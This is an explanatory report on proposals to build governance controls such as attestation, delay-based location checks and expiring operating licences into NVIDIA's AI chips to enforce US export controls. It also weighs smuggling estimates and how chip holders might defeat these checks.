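# NVIDIA and the Proposals to Build Governance Controls into AI Chips

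## Why the proposals centre on NVIDIA, and what its chips can already prove

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that supply most of the world's computing power for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China. Several research groups have proposed going further and building the rules into the hardware. They call this a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature of a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. The rule might cover who can hold the chip, which country it can operate in, or what its holder can do with it. Firmware is the low-level software, signed by the manufacturer, that a chip must load before it can run.

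Most of the proposals date from 2024 or later. They come from policy institutes such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Although they cover any advanced AI chip in principle, in practice they are about NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA has publicly objected to them, though in late 2026 it began to require location checks of some customers.

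### The chokepoint argument

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for attaching rules to chips rather than to software or data. It starts with the amount of hardware that advanced AI needs. Training and running a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, along with fast networking, cooling and a large power supply. Ordinary processors are too slow and too expensive.

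Installations of that size are hard to hide. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, and many of those did other work. Chips are also what economists call excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using them. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because once someone publishes or steals them, further copies cost almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed, but they cannot measure a research team's talent that way.

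The last premise is that few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues used a figure of more than 90% for NVIDIA's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. If all the premises hold, a government with power over these few firms can set terms for a large part of frontier AI.

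TSMC and ASML are chokepoints too, and US export policy already uses both. But a rule about how a finished chip behaves has to be built into its design. NVIDIA decides what security hardware goes into its GPUs and signs their firmware.

NVIDIA's share of the market now looks smaller than 90%, partly because the newer figures count more kinds of chip. The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of all AI accelerators, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are not GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the end of 2025 about half of the accelerators sold had come from NVIDIA, and its chips supplied just over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity.

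Those rivals are half of the main objection to the chokepoint argument. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that the total computing power of Google's TPUs shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* found that smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026. A US law could still cover Google's and AMD's chips as easily as NVIDIA's, because both rivals are American companies that also depend on TSMC. A private arrangement with NVIDIA alone would miss them.

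Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, is a harder case because it has its own manufacturing chain outside American reach. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60% as domestic chip makers grow, though it also puts those makers five to ten years behind NVIDIA and AMD. A mechanism that buyers there dislike would give them another reason to switch to domestic chips.

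The other half of the objection is that training a model of a given capability keeps getting cheaper. By Epoch AI's figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million in five years, and better algorithms lower the cost further. A rule that covers only very large clusters will therefore miss increasingly capable models unless regulators keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more ordinary users.

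Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They list algorithmic progress, dangerous models that need little computing power, and the incentive to evade or decouple among the limits of the approach. But the most advanced models at any given time still need very large clusters, and most of the chips in those clusters are NVIDIA's. The chokepoint is real but likely to weaken, which is a problem for mechanisms that take years to build.

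### What export controls leave open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, can refuse a chip shipment or attach conditions to it. Once the chip has left, however, whoever physically holds it controls who can use it, and BIS relies on paperwork, occasional inspections and criminal cases after the fact. BIS can compensate by refusing more shipments to more countries, but this costs American firms sales and antagonises friendly governments. Looser policy leaves the same difficulty, because any condition on who uses the chips has to hold after delivery. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip to China case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that this change could permit exports of up to a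 million chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best current estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, NVIDIA's flagship chip of 2022, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

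Epoch AI's published figure blends two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, based on exports, it built a database of alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for allegations that might be false and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, and arrived at about 530,000. For the second, based on sales in China, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000.

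Epoch AI's estimate has two main weaknesses. First, nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its figure partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, two cases make up about nine-tenths of the database. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips through a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported 136,000 GPUs or more according to press reports, while NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI allows for that in its model.

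An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips seems likely, but a more exact figure would need a better way of finding chips than in-person counts.

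Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would miss the computing power that Chinese companies can get by renting NVIDIA chips in other countries. US rules generally allow such rentals.

### The CNAS proposal

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed closing the gap with controls built into the chip itself, which it calls "on-chip governance". It claims that much of the necessary technology is already on the market, in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. Such technology stops iPhones from installing unauthorised applications and lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many online games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

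On this account, AI chips lack a hardened security module that ties these functions together. The module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, an operating licence (a digital key that the holder must renew). If either check failed, the chip would not run. CNAS wanted such a module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, along with a system for tracking ownership and some physical inspections.

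How strong the module must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A minimally adversarial holder makes little effort to bypass the mechanism. A covert adversary will try but wants to avoid discovery, so hardware that shows lasting signs of tampering may be enough if inspectors visit occasionally. An open adversary does not care about being discovered, so the hardware has to resist the attack by itself. CNAS describes full tamper-proofing as a goal to work towards over later generations of chips.

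The report estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate security with 18 months to four years of technical work. Epoch AI has found that a leading AI chip stays in use for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release, so chips without the new module would remain important for years after the first chips with it went on sale. As an interim step, CNAS suggested a firmware update that would put an early form of operating licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion.

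To give firms a reason to add specified security features, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department offer them "advance export market commitments", which are promises of future access to foreign buyers in return. The government might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption against granting licences for sales to lower-risk customers in China. This would cost no public money, but it would motivate firms only while their access to foreign buyers is restricted. When BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, NVIDIA gained some of that access for a chip it already sold.

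Before the report came out, BIS had already asked for public comment on such technical solutions, in the October 2023 notice that tightened the chip controls. CNAS took the request as a signal and advised chip firms to move early.

### What an NVIDIA data-centre GPU contains

NVIDIA's documentation supports much of the CNAS claim. The company fuses a private signing key into the silicon of each of its current data-centre GPUs during manufacture. According to NVIDIA, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. The key lets the chip produce digital signatures that anyone can check against a matching public key, and a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA shows that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

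The key would be of limited use if the chip ran whatever code it was given. NVIDIA says the H100 starts up with a "secure and measured boot". In a secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before loading it. In a measured boot, it also records a cryptographic fingerprint of what it loads, called a measurement. Changing even one character of the code changes the measurement.

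Old firmware is a further problem because NVIDIA's signature on it remains valid, so a holder who disliked a new restriction might try to reinstall an earlier version without it. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of one line of Hopper systems (the H100's generation) that going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That may mean that the hardware prevents it, or only that NVIDIA will not help, a difference that matters much more to a regulator than to a customer.

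NVIDIA sells confidential computing on top of these features. It sets up a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Someone has to switch this mode on before the GPU starts. On the newer Blackwell generation, it can cover up to eight GPUs at once, with the links between them encrypted.

Remote attestation connects all this to the outside world. It is a cryptographic exchange in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware to a distant party. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* outlines the process, and a developer's post on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the order of the steps:

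1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and sends it to the machine that houses the GPU. This is the challenge. Since nobody could have known the number in advance, a recording of an old reply will not pass.
2. The driver, the software through which the host machine controls the GPU, asks a small processor inside the GPU for its measurements.
3. The GPU returns an attestation report, which contains the measurements and the nonce. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the one from the factory.
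4. The verifier follows the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that they are still valid, and checks the signature on the report.
5. The verifier obtains NVIDIA's reference measurements, the "golden" values for authentic firmware and drivers. NVIDIA signs these too, and the verifier checks that nobody has revoked the certificate behind them.
6. The verifier compares the two sets of measurements and issues a verdict.

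NVIDIA runs a cloud service that performs the comparison and returns a signed result, and it also offers software that lets customers perform the comparison themselves. The fields in the result, described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, include whether the nonce matched, which driver and firmware versions the GPU is running, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. If the findings are satisfactory, the customer releases the secrets that the job needs, such as the key to an encrypted dataset.

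A good verdict therefore shows that a particular, genuine NVIDIA chip answered the challenge while running firmware and a driver that NVIDIA recognises. This is a useful start for a regulator, because a smuggler cannot pass off one chip as another, and a chip with altered firmware should fail the comparison.

But the attestation verdict does not include the chip's location. NVIDIA discloses in a privacy notice that its attestation service also collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity. An IP address is weak evidence of location because traffic can pass through a relay in another country. The time a chip takes to reply is better evidence, and NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can also check location.

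Attestation also doesn't show who owns the chip. If someone kept a register of sales, an investigator could use the chip's identity to find its first buyer, but that buyer may have resold it. Attestation reveals even less about what the chip is used for. The measurements cover firmware and drivers, not the model being trained, and confidential computing is designed to keep that kind of information from outsiders. CNAS believes that trusted execution environments could let a developer prove selected facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing the rest. That would require more than the standard attestation report.

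### Protecting a customer and constraining an owner

All of these features depend on someone at the site wanting them to work. Suppose a hospital rents GPUs from a cloud company to analyse patient records. The hospital switches on confidential computing, requests the attestation, and withholds its data if the check fails. The cloud company houses the hardware and could in theory attack it, but doing so would risk its contracts and reputation.

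Under an export rule, by contrast, the owner, operator and user of a smuggled chip may be the same party, and that party would prefer the check to fail or never take place. It does not have to switch on confidential computing or answer any challenge. It can also keep the chip on its own premises for as long as it likes. CNAS says that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

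The iPhone and the gaming computer both restrict what their owners can do with them, which shows that such controls are possible in a mass-market product. But the rewards for defeating them are much smaller than they would be for AI chips. Epoch AI's database includes a single grey-market order worth $120 million, and a buyer on that scale could pay for a great deal of laboratory work to defeat a chip's controls.

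It is also unclear how well anyone outside NVIDIA understands the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study of the system and the attacks it aims to prevent, had to piece together its account from scattered sources and experiments, and filled some of the gaps with informed speculation. A hospital might reasonably take NVIDIA's word for the rest, but a government that based its export policy on the same features would want them tested by people trying to break them. CNAS recommended such testing, beginning with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips.

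Better security would still not determine what happens when a chip fails its check or its holder ignores the challenge. The cloud company in the example would lose a customer, but a smuggler would lose nothing unless the authorities could find the chip or stop it from working. CNAS therefore paired verification with an operating licence.

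## How a chip's location can be checked

To find a diverted chip, the authorities could hide a tracking device in its shipment, keep a register of where every chip belongs, or have the chip prove roughly where it is. Most recent proposals concern the last method, which researchers call location verification. It works best alongside a register, and hidden trackers can cover some of what it misses.

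### Trackers and registers

According to an August 2025 Reuters report, US authorities already hide location trackers in some shipments of servers containing NVIDIA and AMD chips. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays that some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside servers from Dell and Super Micro. The authorities chose shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion and wanted evidence for prosecutions. A tracker can follow a server through warehouses and across borders, but someone has to suspect the shipment beforehand, and a smuggler who finds the device can throw it away.

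A register would record each chip's identity, its owner and where it should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to governments' accounting for nuclear material, with an entry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction. CNAS has suggested that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS's licence and export filings currently show how much a company has received over time but not what it has on its premises. Only a special class of approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

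A register is reliable only if the reports entered in it are accurate. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to count. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A replica could not sign a cryptographic challenge, which is one attraction of checking the chip directly.

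### Why GPS suits data centres poorly

Satellite positioning is accurate to within a few metres, but the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. A GPS receiver in the chip could get them from a rooftop antenna, but the chip would then depend on equipment its owner controls.

The owner could also feed the receiver false signals. Civilian GPS is unencrypted, and *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) cites a demonstration that faked it for about $200. In another experiment, University of Texas researchers steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. Receivers that resist such attacks need extra antennas or gyroscopes, and an AI chip has little room for them. Encrypted GPS signals are mostly for military use.

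### Timing a reply

The main alternative uses the time a message takes to travel. IAPS set out the general method, and an unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns it into a fuller procedure:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The ordinary processor in the same machine handles the network connection, but it should only pass on the signed message and never have access to the key.
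3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, as in remote attestation.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can slow a reply but nothing can make one arrive impossibly early.
5. The landmark converts this time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks can do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

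The conversion rests on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The message has to go out and come back, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a landmark server in the city sends the chip a request. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 ms after the server sent the request, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away. A round trip there would take at least 13 ms, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China.

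If the reply takes 40 ms instead, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away. That range includes nearly all of China as well as Singapore. The chip may be where it should be, on a slow connection, but the check can't rule out that it is in China.

Signals usually travel through glass fibre, at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Using this lower speed shrinks the circle in which the chip could be, so a 4 ms reply would put it within 400 km. However, a determined owner might beat this limit with a faster radio or laser link. Nobody can beat a limit based on the vacuum speed, but IAPS's experiments with real network times suggested that such a limit would often fail to clear nearby chips, perhaps in more than half of cases.

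The result can depend on the signal speed assumed. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. At the vacuum speed, the limit would be about 1,400 km, which includes part of north-eastern China. A landmark in Tokyo would remove the doubt, which is why the method needs more servers near restricted countries. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on Taiwan's side would need a round-trip time under 0.9 ms to exclude the mainland with certainty.

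### What an owner can fake

An owner who wants to hide a chip can easily delay its replies, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. To seem closer than it is, the chip would have to reply before the challenge arrived, which it cannot do because the reply depends on a random number in the challenge. Using a relay in Singapore to forward the challenge to a chip in Shanghai does not help either, because the measured time includes the round trip between the two cities.

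*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence: a fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far. Replies are often slow for reasons other than distance. In data that IAPS collected, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

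The method is weaker if a regulator wants to know exactly where a chip is. The system then has to estimate the location from several imperfect response times, and an owner can distort the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites an experiment that moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An attacker who controls a third of the landmarks could shift it by about 700 km. If the system assumes ordinary internet speeds, an owner could also make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing a private fibre line, at perhaps $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. IAPS therefore recommends starting with the narrower task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country.

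The location check depends on keeping the chip's private key secret. Anyone who extracted the key could copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for location checks. Laboratories can already use focused ion beams and laser microscopes to read secrets from some kinds of chip.

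Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to identify a chip without the key. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units update it, so the result works as a fingerprint, and each new random input produces a new fingerprint. They ran the program 480 times on 24 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was correct every time.

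But each run took about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back. The verifier would have to subtract the expected running time, and a 1% error in that figure would add more than 4,000 km of uncertainty to the chip's location. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could use the saved time to hide the fact that the chip had been moved. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and note that nobody knows whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature. In their test, software told a couple of dozen NVIDIA chips apart, but they did not use it to locate any.

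### Accuracy and cost

The better evidence on the method's accuracy comes from other networked machines. The unsigned design document cites Kohls and Diaz (2022), who located machines to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024), who reached similar precision in the United States using 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as open questions how accurate the method would be in and around countries under export controls, how to limit false alarms, and whether it could handle millions of chips.

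IAPS estimated that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, since most countries are far from China and Russia. Each landmark server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to keep in a data centre, so 40 servers would cost about $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. IAPS describes the per-server figures as extremely tentative, but even if they were ten times too low, the landmarks would cost a small fraction of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027.

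*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". This differs from IAPS's assessment mainly because IAPS priced the landmark servers, while the system CSET recommends also needs an organisation to run them, someone to track where each chip should be as it changes hands, and inspectors to visit sites when a check fails. These are continuing costs that grow with the number of chips and alarms. If a scheme covered a million chips and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to account for 10,000 chips, though many would probably be at the same sites.

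### CSET's case for timing plus inspections

CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the options it reviewed, only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which it calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. GPS, methods based on network addresses, inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips in for examination all fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald warn, for example, that a company could stage a video tour of its data centre or generate the footage with AI.

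Researchers do not agree on every method. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests, which require a user to send back selected chips at short notice, as highly effective, but CSET rejected a similar method, mail-in inspection. Both studies still favour timing as a routine check, with inspections when something looks wrong.

CSET compared the methods' costs by simulating how many diverted chips each would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. Because the result holds across so many assumptions, it is fairly strong evidence that timing checks are the cheaper way to find diverted chips, but not that they would catch most smugglers. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

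CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location. Otherwise, responsibility could be lost as chips pass from distributors to resellers to other buyers. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party, but CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. A chip designer would have a conflict of interest because it might have to report the customers who provide its revenue. CSET says BIS should let companies try different methods before deciding whether to mandate one.

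### Where the check fails

CSET supports location verification because it generates leads and makes smuggling harder. But it concludes that "significant shortcomings" limit the method's net value, and that policymakers have paid too little attention to them.

One limitation is precision. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to reliably separate neighbouring data centres. A chip moved from an approved company's building to a front company's warehouse across town could still pass the check.

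The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, the check will correctly show that the GPU is in Malaysia. The Commerce Department has introduced new remote-access rules that affect Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Enforcing those rules depends on cloud companies knowing their customers, because remote use doesn't affect how long the chip takes to respond to a landmark.

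Chips that are switched off or disconnected are harder to locate. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing reveals little about where a chip is during shipping and storage, before anyone installs it. A smuggler can divert the chip at that stage and never connect it to a landmark. Some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and regulators would need another way to check those, such as inspections. The unsigned design would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, so that the register could show why it had stopped responding to checks.

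Even then, a chip that stops responding may only have broken. If 500 chips from the same order stopped responding in the same week, the regulator would have good reason to send an inspector, though the owner can still refuse entry. The register matters most here, because the regulator can notice such a pattern only if it knows that the chips exist and when they should be online.

IAPS accepts that a capable and motivated state could defeat the system. It compares location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses the most sophisticated attempts. The comparison is fair for small resellers who want to avoid trouble but less fair for smugglers who can afford laboratory attacks.

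### What Fleet Intelligence does

In December 2025, NVIDIA told Wccftech that it had developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it.

In a 2026 developer post, NVIDIA describes the product as a monitoring service that helps customers find overheating, faulty or idle chips. Location is only a small part of it. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each machine with GPUs. The agent collects data on power, temperature, use, errors and network connections, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. Once a day, or when the customer asks, the agent also gets signed measurements from each GPU and has NVIDIA's attestation service check them. The customer sees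 the results on a dashboard that can group machines by site.

The post does not explain how the service locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the server together with communication delays, which would make it similar to the IAPS design. In that design, the landmark times the chip's signed reply, so the same message shows both which chip answered and how far away it could be. If Fleet Intelligence instead measures the delay to the agent and checks the GPU's signature separately, an owner might run the agent in Singapore and fetch the signatures from a GPU in China. NVIDIA could settle this by publishing the protocol.

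Customers install the agent, can read its source code, and can save a sample of the data it collects to see what NVIDIA will receive. They can also download reports, and NVIDIA presents the location feature as a way for customers to show BIS auditors where their chips are. But because operators control the machine the agent runs on, a dishonest one could try to alter any data the GPU doesn't sign.

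Fleet Intelligence also doesn't fully cover some chips that the researchers had in mind. It can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 is capable of attestation, so this limit comes from the service. NVIDIA runs the service, whereas CSET would have an independent operator run the landmark servers.

The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the settings of the machine it monitors. If an operator removes the agent, the machine will disappear from the dashboard, but the software will not stop its chips from running.

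## Chips that need a licence to keep working

A location check can show a regulator that a chip is probably in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An operating licence could stop it, because the chip shuts down or works only in part if its key is not renewed. An operating licence is separate from an export licence, which is the government's permission to ship the chip.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider licence expiry the only reliable basis for a remote off-switch, because the owner of a diverted chip controls what reaches it and could block a shutdown signal by unplugging a cable. With expiring licences, the regulator disables the chip by ceasing to sign new licences, and doesn't have to find the chip or send it anything.

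The security module that CNAS proposed would block a chip whose licence had expired. It would also require current firmware, so holders would have to install fixes for newly found security flaws. CNAS intended the block for owners who had acquired chips in breach of export rules and users who refused a legally required check. A regulator could, for example, withhold the next licence from any chip that had stopped responding to its landmark servers.

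### How a chip counts down

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version called offline licensing, in which the chip needs no live connection to whoever issues the licence. The licence grants a set amount of use, a meter records that use, and the chip throttles its performance when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme under which customers pay to unlock features of a processor.

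Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update:

1. The regulator creates a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a processor does its work. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
2. When the chip starts up, it looks for an unused licence. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before.
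3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it has none, it requests one and refuses to compute until a valid one arrives.

Suppose a regulator issues licence number 8 to a GPU in Singapore, with an allowance of 3.9 quadrillion cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the GPU uses about 130 trillion a day, so the licence lasts 30 days. On day 10, someone unplugs the GPU to smuggle it into China. In Petrie's design, the GPU loses any unused allowance when the power goes off, so the remaining 20 days are lost. To run the GPU again, the smuggler needs licence 9, because the chip has recorded number 8 and won't accept it twice, and a licence for another GPU names a different chip.

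An owner might have saved up several licences before the chip disappeared. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, the regulator could demand proof that a chip had used its old ones. The regulator would also have to choose the allowance carefully, because a larger one means fewer renewals for honest owners but gives a diverted chip more working time.

Memory is another constraint, because the chip has to record used licences where its owner cannot rewrite them. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would cover more than eight years of monthly licences but less than two years of weekly ones. Restarts would shorten these periods, because each one discards the current licence.

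### What NVIDIA could build on

Petrie estimated that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had a few common security features. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 lists two of them: firmware authentication and "rollback protection", which stops a chip from starting with older firmware. Rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum allowed version, so Petrie inferred that the H100 has the essential features. RAND found that the H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

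NVIDIA would still have to write firmware that reads licences and halts the chip when it has no valid one, and find secure memory for recording the licences. The counters are a weak point because engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. A regulator would also want a chip's attestation report to show which licences the chip had used and the oldest firmware the chip would accept.

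Distributing the licences would be more familiar, because NVIDIA already licenses software to data centres that have no connection to its servers. Customers download the licences from a portal and upload them by hand to a machine on their own network. To get operating licences, the owner of a disconnected cluster could send the regulator a list of chip identities, by email if necessary, and receive a batch of signed files.

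Chips that NVIDIA has already sold are a bigger problem, because the update works only if the holder installs it. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a legitimate cloud company, but it would have little effect on a smuggler. The chips that have already reached China, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s, would probably keep running on their old firmware.

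NVIDIA has tried restricting its customers' chips before. In 2021 it introduced Lite Hash Rate, a limit on cryptocurrency mining meant to keep its gaming cards available to gamers, but the limit did not last. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of job it was running. But owners would still want to remove the restriction, and a data-centre GPU is worth far more than a gaming card. The failure of Lite Hash Rate is a reason to doubt that firmware alone could enforce a licence for long.

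### Limiting which chips can work together

Basic offline licensing treats all uses of a chip alike. RAND's "fixed set" would let buyers use chips freely in small groups while preventing them from pooling the chips into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Such training depends on fast links because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. In a fixed set, each chip could communicate at high speed only with a preset group, called a pod. One idea from BIS's request for comment would limit traffic outside the pod to less than one gigabyte per second.

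Chips in large clusters regularly fail, so a pod needs a secure way to accept replacements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a more flexible version, in which a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips that each one may communicate with. An owner has to break the controls on every chip to defeat a licensing scheme, but with either of these designs it may be enough to break them on a few chips and use those to carry averaged results between pods.

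Developers are also learning to train models over slower links. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing the fixed set alongside more ambitious designs, but calls the set's long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable". Licences and location checks should hold up better, since they apply to each chip separately.

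### Proving what a chip has done

If the chip signs its meter readings, the owner can also use them to show a regulator how much computation the chip performed. Proving that a developer did not carry out a large training run is harder, because the developer could report its small jobs and leave out the big one. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that the developer provide signed records of every job and all idle time, which must add up to the data centre's full capacity.

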